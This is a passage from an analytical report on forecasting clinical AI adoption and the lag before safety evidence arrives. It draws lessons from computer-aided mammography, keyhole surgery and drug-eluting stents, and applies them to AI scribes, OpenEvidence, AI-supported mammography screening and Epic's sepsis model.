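The technology's own history can narrow the full range of 35% to 72%. The AMA's figures for 2023 and 2026 imply a 10-to-90 time of between 8 and 11 years at these ceilings. The forecast should therefore centre on the eight-year column and lean towards the slower one, at roughly 38 to 52%. Adoption could still follow the four-year column if employers suddenly extend their licences to everyone. At slow speeds the ceiling barely affects a two-year forecast, so there is little point in debating it yet, although it would matter a great deal for a forecast of 2035.

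Access and regular use need separate forecasts. Suppose 90% of physicians work somewhere with an ambient tool by January 2028. A third of the Permanente Medical Group's physicians tried its scribe in the first ten weeks, and 68% of Canadian family doctors with a scribe used it frequently. If the share of physicians with access who use the tool regularly falls between those two figures, 30% to 61% of all physicians will be regular users. The forecast also needs a definition of "regularly" that somebody will measure, such as using the tool to draft notes for at least half of visits.

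A forecast should also list the events that would change it. For ambient documentation, these include a new federal payment, a cut by insurers to the more expensive billing codes, and a large EHR vendor giving the feature away. Each should have its own forecast, written in advance. Otherwise a forecaster can blame any miss on an unforeseeable event, as almost every EHR forecaster could have done with HITECH.

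When the result arrives, the first step is to check that the question and the group of respondents have not changed. The next is to compare the forecast's error with those of simpler methods: assuming no change, continuing the last survey's rise in a straight line, and assuming physicians will do what they say they plan to do. For example, an eight-point error is good if the straight line missed by twenty points but poor if it missed by three.

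## When evidence arrived for earlier technologies

A forecaster needs to estimate the evidence lag as well as the adoption curve. Three technologies that spread quickly show how long the lag can be: software that marks possible tumours on mammograms, keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, and stents that release a drug inside the heart's arteries.

In each case, the first serious warnings came within a few years of wide use. Better evidence took much longer, and doctors did not always change their practice when it came.

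| Technology | Uptake | First serious warnings | Later evidence | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided mammography, US | Under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, 74% in 2008 | 2007 | Studies published in 2011 and 2015 | Kept rising, to 83% in 2012 |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | 0% to about 80% of US gallbladder removals, 1988–1992 | Early 1990s | Injury rates from 1994 to 2014 | Became the standard operation |
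| Drug-eluting stents | Rapid from 2002 | 2004 and 2006 | Swedish registry of stents implanted 2007–2014 | Fell between 2006 and 2008, then newer versions followed |

The three mammography percentages are not a single series. The 74% covers Medicare patients, while the 83% covers only digital mammograms from a network of clinics that share data for research.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

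Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each mark deserves a closer look. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The share reached 74% in 2008, ten years after approval, so nearly all of the growth came in the last seven years.

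*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) used Medicare bills to count screening mammograms with CAD, and found 2.26 million out of 5.73 million (39%) in 2004. A straight line from there to the 2008 figure passes 50% in 2005, so 2005 is a reasonable date for the start of wide use.

Two years later, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a large study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002, and seven of them introduced CAD during that time. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whose mammogram was read as clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists caught) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity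 could easily be due to chance. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after.

Fenton's team then repeated the work on a larger scale. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* describes their 2011 study of more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 clinics, 25 of which had adopted CAD. Specificity was again lower with CAD. The odds of catching a cancer were 6% higher, but this gain was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers looked only at invasive cancers. Any benefit seemed to lie in finding ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, less dangerous form confined to the milk ducts.

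By then most clinics had replaced film with digital machines, so defenders of CAD could argue that the results were out of date. Lehman and colleagues addressed this objection by studying 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup result.

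Measured from 2005, the lag was two years to the first large study and ten to the one that dealt with the main objections. Much of this was research time, as each of the three studies appeared four to six years after the last mammogram it covered. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to wait a year to see which women develop cancer and then match the mammograms to cancer registries. But Fenton's team had data on cancers up to the end of 2003. If their first results had come out a year after that, radiologists would have been using CAD for 39% of Medicare screenings. When the results came out in 2007, the share was about two-thirds.

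### Why the early studies looked better

Early studies had suggested that CAD would find many more cancers. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, estimated a 21.2% increase in sensitivity. They studied 377 women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had been read as normal or benign. Radiologists who reviewed those mammograms judged that 123 should have led to further tests. Based on the software's record on missed cancers, it would have flagged an estimated 80 of the 123.

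Brem and colleagues then counted the 377 cancers that radiologists found and the 123 chances they missed as 500 opportunities to detect cancer. Radiologists detected cancer in 377 of these (75.4%) without CAD and would have detected it in 457 (91.4%) with CAD, a relative increase of 21.2%.

That calculation counts a cancer as found if the software marked it, but in a clinic the radiologist also has to act on the mark. If radiologists had acted on only a quarter of the 80 correct marks, sensitivity would have risen by 4 percentage points instead of 16, close to the 3.6 points that Fenton's team later saw in practice.

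Radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks. Suppose the software marks every cancer but also makes two false marks per mammogram. In a test set where half the mammograms show cancer, one mark in five is right. In a screening clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, about one mark in 400 is right. Lehman and colleagues make a similar calculation from the most optimistic published view of CAD, that it finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, the radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, also gives false marks as the likely reason that CAD's good test results did not carry over to screening.

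Radiologists also perform differently in such experiments than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had already read in the clinic. They performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. If radiologists read worse in a laboratory, software has more room to help them than it would at work.

CAD could also do harm by leaving a cancer unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible tumour if the software had not marked it. A study that counts only the cancers the software marks cannot detect this effect.

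### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts using a camera and long instruments. Assuming its use grew at a steady pace, the method would have reached half of American gallbladder removals in about 1990.

The main danger was bile duct injury. Surgeons have to cut the small duct that drains the gallbladder, but on a flat screen, from an unfamiliar angle, they can easily mistake the main bile duct for it. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a review, gives injury rates of under 0.2% for open surgery and between 0.5% and 1.5% for the new operation in hospitals' reports from the early 1990s. In one state, the number of bile duct repairs nearly tripled between 1988 and 1992. Most surgeons had learned the operation in courses of one to three days and then practised it without structured supervision.

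Evidence of harm arrived within about two years of wide use, without a randomised trial, because surgeons had a century of experience with the open operation and knew roughly how many injuries to expect. How much injuries rose is less certain. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites large studies of open surgery in which between 0.17% and 0.5% of patients had bile leaks, one common result of an injury. Some of the early figures for keyhole surgery look much less alarming when compared with the upper end of that range.

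Surgeons kept performing laparoscopic cholecystectomy and got better at it. *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Schmidt, Ezer and Antal, 1997) reports 17 injuries at one Hungarian hospital over four and a half years, a rate of 0.68%. Two patients died of the complications. The rate in the most recent period was 0.14%, which could be a single injury in about 700 operations, so it is weak evidence by itself. A much larger analysis of 307,788 cases, cited in the Brandenburg paper, also found a decline, from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

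Later evidence supports the rapid adoption of keyhole surgery for gallstones better than that of the other two technologies. The operation is now standard treatment, and its injury rate is close to that of the open surgery it replaced. But more patients were injured in the early years, while surgeons were still learning it. If surgeons had been as good in the late 1990s as they were by the early 2010s, about 470 fewer patients in every 100,000 would have been injured. Better training before the operation spread might have prevented many of those injuries without denying anyone its benefits.

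### Drug-eluting stents

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Tissue often grew inside the original bare-metal stents and narrowed the artery again. Drug-eluting stents release a drug that slows this growth. They did well in trials, and cardiologists adopted them quickly after 2002.

But the drug also slows the growth of the thin layer of cells that normally covers the metal, and blood can clot on metal that stays exposed. With bare-metal stents, clots usually formed within a month. According to *Evolution of Coronary Stents*, a 2004 report described four patients with drug-eluting stents whose clots formed between 335 and 442 days after the procedure. All four had recently stopped taking anti-clotting drugs, and all had heart attacks.

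Four cases were too few to show how common the problem was. The alarm came in 2006, when researchers at a cardiology congress in Barcelona presented two analyses of pooled data that found more deaths among patients with drug-eluting stents. *Stent Thrombosis*, another review, says cardiologists soon called the episode the "ESC Firestorm", after the European Society of Cardiology. Use of the stents declined over the next two years.

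*Stent thrombosis rates the first year and beyond* later analysed Swedish registry data on 207,291 stents implanted between January 2007 and January 2014, and counted 2,268 clots. In the first year, the older drug-eluting stents had a 44% lower risk of clotting than bare-metal ones, but after that year their risk was 82% higher. A study that followed patients for only twelve months would have found these drug-eluting stents safer and missed the later danger.

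The registry also supports the newer drug-eluting stents that manufacturers developed after the alarm, whose risk was 52% lower than that of bare-metal stents in the first year and not significantly different afterwards. The 2006 warning was therefore right about late clots in the stents then on sale, but it would have been a poor reason to abandon the technology. Patients were not randomly assigned to a stent, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result even after adjustment.

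### What made the evidence slow

Rare harms are hard to detect. *Risk Factors for Coronary Drug-Eluting Stent Thrombosis* puts late clotting at 0.2 to 0.3% of patients a year in simple cases and 0.4 to 0.6% in ordinary practice. If one kind of stent clots in 0.4% of patients a year and another in 0.2%, researchers running a one-year trial with 500 patients in each group would expect two clots in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, they would need nearly 12,000 patients in each group.

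Individual doctors are even less able to detect these effects from their own cases. A surgeon who injures the bile duct in 0.6% of operations has a better than even chance of injuring none of the first 100 patients, and could reasonably conclude that the warnings didn't apply to them. Even on the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would find only two extra cancers a year with CAD, which is too few to notice.

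Yet bile duct injuries were also rare, and surgeons recognised the problem quickly, partly because the injury happened in the organ they had just operated on and usually became obvious soon afterwards. A cancer that a radiologist misses with CAD may come to light months later, perhaps at another hospital, and only a comparison of large groups can show whether the software played a part. A forecaster estimating an evidence lag should therefore consider how easily someone could trace a single bad outcome to the technology, as well as how often such outcomes occur.

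#### The disappearing comparison group

Comparing large groups of users and non-users becomes harder as a technology spreads, because non-users become fewer and less typical. In Lehman and colleagues' data, only 21% of the mammograms were read without CAD. Of the women in that group, 34% were Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 7% of those whose mammograms were read with CAD. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustment works only for recorded characteristics. Even among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the comparison was uneven, since half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms.

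Uneven adoption can preserve a comparison group for longer. *Perioperative magnetic resonance imaging in breast cancer care* studied MRI scans around the time of breast cancer surgery, another practice that spread quickly without proven benefit, in 147 networks of American doctors who shared patients. Between 2004–2005 and 2008–2009, use rose from 33% to 72% of patients in the networks that adopted fastest, but only from 3% to 15% in the slowest. Researchers could in principle have compared patients in the fast and slow networks for years. But the faster networks had more cancer specialists and more patients with high incomes, so their patients might have done better even without the scans.

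A randomised trial avoids this problem if it starts early enough. The main trial of CAD, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), enrolled 31,057 women and compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. That comparison is useful in countries where two people read every mammogram, but it could not show whether CAD helped a radiologist working alone, the normal situation in the United States.

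#### Who paid, and for what

Nobody who profited from CAD had much reason to find out whether it worked in practice. The manufacturer had won approval with studies of selected mammograms, and clinics could bill for the software without showing that their patients did better. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, provided most of the money for Fenton's and Lehman's studies. It had already paid to build the research network that linked mammograms to cancer registries. Without that network, both teams would have had to collect hundreds of thousands of records themselves. The Swedish stent registry was similarly valuable because it recorded every patient regardless of which stent the doctor chose.

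Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD in 2015, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year. Like HITECH's payments for electronic records, these payments rewarded use instead of results. UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution* reports on a later commentary by two doctors, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, who want Medicare to tie payment for imaging AI to better patient outcomes. If Medicare had paid for CAD only at clinics that sent their results to a registry, it would have learned whether CAD worked sooner and at lower cost.

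The products also kept changing. The manufacturer had updated its software by the time Fenton's team published their first study, and their second study covered film when clinics were moving to digital machines. Each change gave supporters a fair reason to doubt the latest results and wait for the next study. Such doubts proved correct for stents, because the newer models were safer, but the digital version of CAD did no better than the old one.

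### Whether bad results changed practice

Use of CAD kept growing after evidence against it was published. It rose from about two-thirds of Medicare screenings in 2007 to 74% in 2008, and three years after Fenton's first study, the paper based on the Medicare bills still concluded that radiologists "have embraced it". By 2012 the share in the research network was 83%. So some clinics started using CAD when they could already have read that it led to more biopsies without finding more cancer. They did so partly because they were buying digital machines, which made CAD easier to add, and because insurers would pay them for using it.

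A short evidence lag therefore helps only if people who have not yet adopted the technology are willing to act on the results, and many evidently were not willing to do so with CAD.

Payment changed a decade after the first large study. Fenton called for an end to Medicare coverage of CAD in a 2015 commentary, reported in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. From January 2017, CAD had no separate billing codes, and a single code covered a mammogram with or without it, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). UCLA Health dates the end of Medicare's payment for CAD to 2018, when Medicare also replaced its own mammography codes, according to a notice from HHS, the US health department. Clinics could still use the software but no longer earned extra for it.

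Researchers had measured the spread of CAD by counting its billing codes. When those codes disappeared, researchers lost their best record of its use and could no longer tell from claims whether radiologists had switched the software off.

Cardiologists reacted to the stent alarm much faster, within two years. Switching was easy, since they could choose a bare-metal stent for the next patient without new equipment or a committee's approval. They were also responding to reports of deaths, whereas the main problem with CAD was that it did not help. Doctors can keep using an unhelpful tool for a long time if it is already installed and someone else pays for it. Use of the painkiller rofecoxib ended even faster than the shift in stents because its maker withdrew it, leaving doctors no choice.

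The three main cases can only be rough guides, but they suggest different forecasts for different kinds of bad news. Evidence of serious harm can cut use within a year or two if a substitute is available. If doctors value the technology and can make it safer, as surgeons did, the same evidence may hardly affect adoption. A finding of no benefit is likely to have little effect until somebody stops paying for the technology, so a forecaster should not assume that use will fall when the study appears.

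## Estimating when safety evidence for clinical AI will arrive

A forecaster can estimate how long a study will take to produce results, then use the adoption curve to estimate how widely the technology will be used by then. The wait depends on what the study measures. Trials of ambient documentation have already reported on doctors' time and exhaustion, but establishing whether patients fare better or worse will take much longer.

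### Putting a study on the adoption curve

On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption grow by a constant factor each year, so

odds when the study reports = odds when it starts × exp(r × L)

Here r is the growth rate and L is the number of years from the start of the study to its publication.

Suppose researchers had begun a three-year trial in mid-2024, when 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in the EHR, or odds of 0.46. At the growth rate of 1.22 a year fitted earlier to the two hospital surveys, the odds would rise to 17.9 in three years, so the results would arrive when about 95% of hospitals had adopted it. At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, the odds would rise only to 1.13, and 53% of hospitals would have adopted it when the results arrived.

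| Growth rate per year | Similar past pace | Adoption after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | Generative AI in hospitals | 61% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.55 | EHRs in hospitals | 44% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.3 | EHRs in doctors' offices | 38% | 53% | 67% |

These figures assume that every hospital will eventually adopt. If some never do, the evidence will, if anything, arrive later in the course of adoption. If adoption levels off at 80% of hospitals, the fitted growth rate is faster, and the trial's results arrive when 79% have adopted, nearly all that ever will.

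Starting the trial earlier would not have solved the problem. On the fast curve, adoption passed 50% of hospitals in early 2025. To report by then, a three-year trial would have had to begin in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Adoption can rise substantially even before a short trial is published. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a two-month trial of AI scribes from November 2024, and *NEJM AI* published it nearly eleven months after it ended. Between the trial's start and its publication, adoption on the fitted curve rose from 41% to 72% of hospitals.

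### Patients exposed before the result

The number of patients exposed depends on adoption throughout the study, as well as on its level at the end. Adding up the logistic curve over the length of the study gives the equivalent number of years of full adoption:

years of full adoption = (1/r) × ln[(1 + odds at the end) / (1 + odds at the start)]

This version of the formula assumes a ceiling of 100%. For the three-year trial, it gives 2.1 years on the fast curve and about 1.3 years on the slow one. The forecaster then multiplies the result by annual visits and by depth of use.

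Suppose a country's hospitals handle 100 million visits a year, and hospitals with the tool use it in 30% of their visits. By the time the trial reports, clinicians will have used it in about 63 million visits on the fast curve and 38 million on the slow one. If it harms one patient in every 10,000 of those visits, it will have harmed about 6,300 patients on the fast curve or 3,800 on the slow one. Doubling the depth of use to 60% of visits would double the number of patients harmed on either curve.

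### How many patients it takes to find a harm

If a harm never happens without AI, researchers need only one case to link it to AI. But usually the harm, such as a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis, also happens without AI, so researchers have to show that AI makes it more frequent.

| Extra harm caused by AI | Patients needed to see at least one case | Patients per group if the harm is otherwise equally rare | Patients per group if 1% suffer it anyway |
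|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 | 15.6 million |

The first column of patient numbers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The other two give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the added risk is ten times smaller, detecting it takes ten times as many patients when the background rate equals the added risk, but nearly a hundred times as many when the background rate stays at 1%.

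Real trials need more patients than this, partly because doctors who receive a tool do not use it for every patient. If they use it in a third of visits, the difference between the groups shrinks to a third of its size, and the trial needs about 1.4 million patients per group instead of 163,000. Patients of the same doctor also tend to have similar results, so 100 patients of one doctor provide less information than 100 patients of different doctors.

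### Trials of ambient documentation

In the UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care. The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily be due to chance. Nabla's gain was small in seconds. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that Nabla users saved 41 seconds a note, while the comparison group saved 18. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

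The UCLA researchers assessed safety mainly by asking the doctors. They learned of one mild adverse event, and doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", which does not give an error rate. Doctors used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits, so a harm that occurred in 1 in 1,000 visits would have affected about 15 patients, too few to notice unless someone was looking for that particular harm.

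The University of Wisconsin's health system tested another scribe, Abridge, by randomising the order in which clinicians received it. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 clinicians started in three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. They wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, 38% of them with AI, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes.

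The Wisconsin trial had two main outcomes and ten secondary ones, and none of the twelve measured patients' health. The closest was whether patients had a follow-up within two weeks. The team also used a language model to score the quality of 7,966 notes, and the average for accuracy was 4.44 out of 5. But rare, serious errors would barely lower that average. If one note in 100 scored 1 instead of the usual score, the average would fall by less than 0.04.

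A pilot at the University of California, Davis, provides better figures on errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 doctors checked 356 AI drafts of their own notes in mid-2024. They found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

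Doctors are supposed to correct such errors before signing. But of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 14.9% went into the record unchanged. If doctors left flawed drafts unedited as often as sound ones, about one note in 125 would enter the record with a potentially serious error. The true rate could be lower, because doctors have less reason to edit a good draft, or higher, because a doctor can edit a draft and still miss an error such as a wrong dose. The pilot also did not compare these notes with notes that doctors wrote themselves, which contain errors too.

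RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a US Veterans Health Administration test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised visits. Thirty raters who did not know which notes were written by AI consistently scored the AI notes lower. This result is a reason for caution about unedited drafts. In a clinic, the relevant comparison is between a draft that a doctor has corrected and a note that a tired doctor wrote at the end of the day.

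By the time the first trial results on ambient documentation appeared in late November 2025, 73% of hospitals had already told the American Hospital Association that they used it. Most hospitals had therefore decided to buy it before the evidence arrived. Most physicians could still consider the evidence before deciding whether to use the tool, since only 28% reported using AI for codes, charts or visit notes two months later.

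By the time a trial of patient outcomes reported, adoption among doctors would be much further along. A three-year trial that began in January 2027 would report in January 2030. By then, between 48% and 72% of physicians would be using such tools, assuming that adoption has a ceiling of 70% to 90% and takes 8 to 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the UCLA researchers want longer studies that measure the quality and cost of care at several institutions.

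### Evaluations of OpenEvidence

For clinical question-answering tools, even accuracy is poorly measured. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven evaluations in a search up to January 2026, and three of them used OpenEvidence only as a comparator for another product. OpenEvidence avoided made-up citations but sometimes misinterpreted the real sources it cited. It did best on questions that clinical guidelines answer, and its accuracy varied in complex cases.

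The review also found that OpenEvidence often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. A tool that rarely changes decisions can do only limited good or harm, except when a fluent answer makes a doctor confident in a wrong decision they had been unsure about. Testing the tool alone would miss this effect.

Researchers have also focused on the less common uses. In *OpenEvidence*, Jeannot points out that most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. Treatment accounted for 33.1% of doctors' questions in the usage logs, more than twice the share for diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

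The largest dispute so far is over which chatbot gives the best answers. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI. In one part, other AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, which the general models may have seen in training. The more convincing part used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians ranked the answers to each without knowing which model had produced them.

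OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest and that their methods were seriously flawed. Oermann stands by the study. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither result shows what happens to patients.

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work to affect patient outcomes. Textbooks never had to pass a trial, and his standard is fair for looking up a dose, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that recommends a treatment for a particular patient. Small error rates also matter when the usage logs contain 271 million questions. If one answer in 10,000 had led to harm, about 27,000 patients would have been affected, and the harm would not appear in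 the logs because they contain no patient outcomes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Image-reading software has the strongest evidence. The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard Swedish method of having two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

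The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

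This is much better evidence than earlier mammography software had when it spread, because it covers cancers that screening missed as well as those it found. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 without it. The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that a difference of this size was a real improvement.

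Researchers studying AI-supported mammography screening released their results in stages. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that interim results in 2023 showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Another early analysis found a 29% increase in cancer detection. The results on interval cancers came last, in January 2026, because researchers had to wait for those cancers to appear. A screening programme could therefore have acted on the workload and detection results well before the interval cancer results were available.

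MASAI tested one way of using AI in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Its result is not direct evidence of whether AI helps an American radiologist who reads alone, and it provides no evidence about software for other kinds of scan.

### Epic's sepsis model

Predictive AI has the longest record of being adopted before independent testing. In 2018 Epic released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first prominent outside test, by researchers at the University of Michigan, appeared in June 2021 and covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. On those figures, about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

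The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 50%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the Michigan team measured 63%, while Epic's information sheet gave 76% to 83%. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill.

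Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the first outside test of this version across several health systems, was published in February 2026, more than three years after the release.

Across 227,091 hospital encounters, the new sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 82% to 92% at the four health systems, and it outperformed the old model at every one. But when Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

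More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, much as clinics had kept using computer-aided mammography.

### Hospitals that test AI on their own patients

A hospital can get some evidence much sooner by testing a model on its own records. This is worthwhile because an alert threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

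Many hospitals do not test their predictive models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models in 2023 had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. In 2024, according to ONC, 82% had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 74% for bias. The share that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.

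These are hospitals' own reports, and the survey did not cover how thorough the tests were. A hospital that compared a few dozen alerts with patients' charts could give the same answer as one that followed thousands of patients.

Everson and colleagues used the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals that test predictive models also adopt generative AI sooner. They counted checks for accuracy, checks for bias, and checks after launch.

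| Checks on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

The hospitals that did no checks were the slowest to start, probably because many had little experience with AI. The most thorough hospitals were as keen as those with one check, but more of them were still planning. Among hospitals that had started or planned to start within a year, those doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started than those doing one, after adjustment for other differences. This may reflect caution, although a single survey cannot show that testing caused the delay. Either way, many of the hospitals best equipped to find problems were not among the first users.

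Local tests are good at finding common problems. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months it contributed to the 2026 study, which was plenty for measuring accuracy. But a single hospital is unlikely to detect an extra harm of 1 in 10,000 this way.

### Waiting for evidence or going ahead

The case for waiting is strongest when a tool is hard to remove, its errors are hard to notice and its benefits are small. Errors in ambient documentation are hard to notice, and its benefits may be small. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day, AI notes would save about 64 hours of work over 10,000 visits going by the UCLA result for Nabla, or about 180 hours going by the Wisconsin result. If the notes cause one extra serious harm in 10,000 visits, one patient is harmed for every 64 to 180 hours saved. If they cause one in 1,000, one patient is harmed for every 6 to 18 hours saved, which few people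 would accept.

Nobody knows the actual rate, and it could be negative, because a doctor who is less tired and looks at the patient instead of the screen may make fewer mistakes. In that case, delay would harm patients as well as doctors. One often-cited estimate of the benefit to clinicians is probably too high. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no control group. Pearlman (2025) warns that clinicians who choose to use scribes may differ from those who do not. The randomised Wisconsin trial is better evidence that scribes give clinicians relief.

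Delaying the adoption of a sepsis model could lead to more deaths. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the new model typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. A hospital that waited three years for that study may have missed chances to treat patients earlier. But a hospital that adopted the first version without waiting would have got a much weaker model, and before the outside tests, hospitals could not have known whether they were getting a stronger or weaker one.

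#### Does fast adoption produce evidence sooner?

Supporters of rapid adoption can argue that delaying adoption also delays safety evidence, because rare harms show up only in large numbers of patients. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million encounters in 14 months. At that pace, a single health system would take about six weeks to reach the 235,000 AI-assisted visits in the table above.

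But researchers also need visits without AI for comparison, and these become scarcer as the tool spreads. A comparison at 95% adoption needs about five times as many patients in total as one at 50%, where the two groups are the same size. Adoption stays between 25% and 75% for less than two years on the fast hospital curve and for more than seven on the slow one. With fast adoption, the best period for a comparison therefore comes sooner but is shorter, and researchers who have not arranged to collect patient outcomes by then will miss it.

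### Ways to shorten the lag

Staged rollout is the most promising option for tools that organisations buy. Some clinicians have to wait for a new tool anyway, so choosing the order at random makes the rollout a randomised trial. Wisconsin did this with its first 66 clinicians. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) sets out the procedures so that others can copy them.

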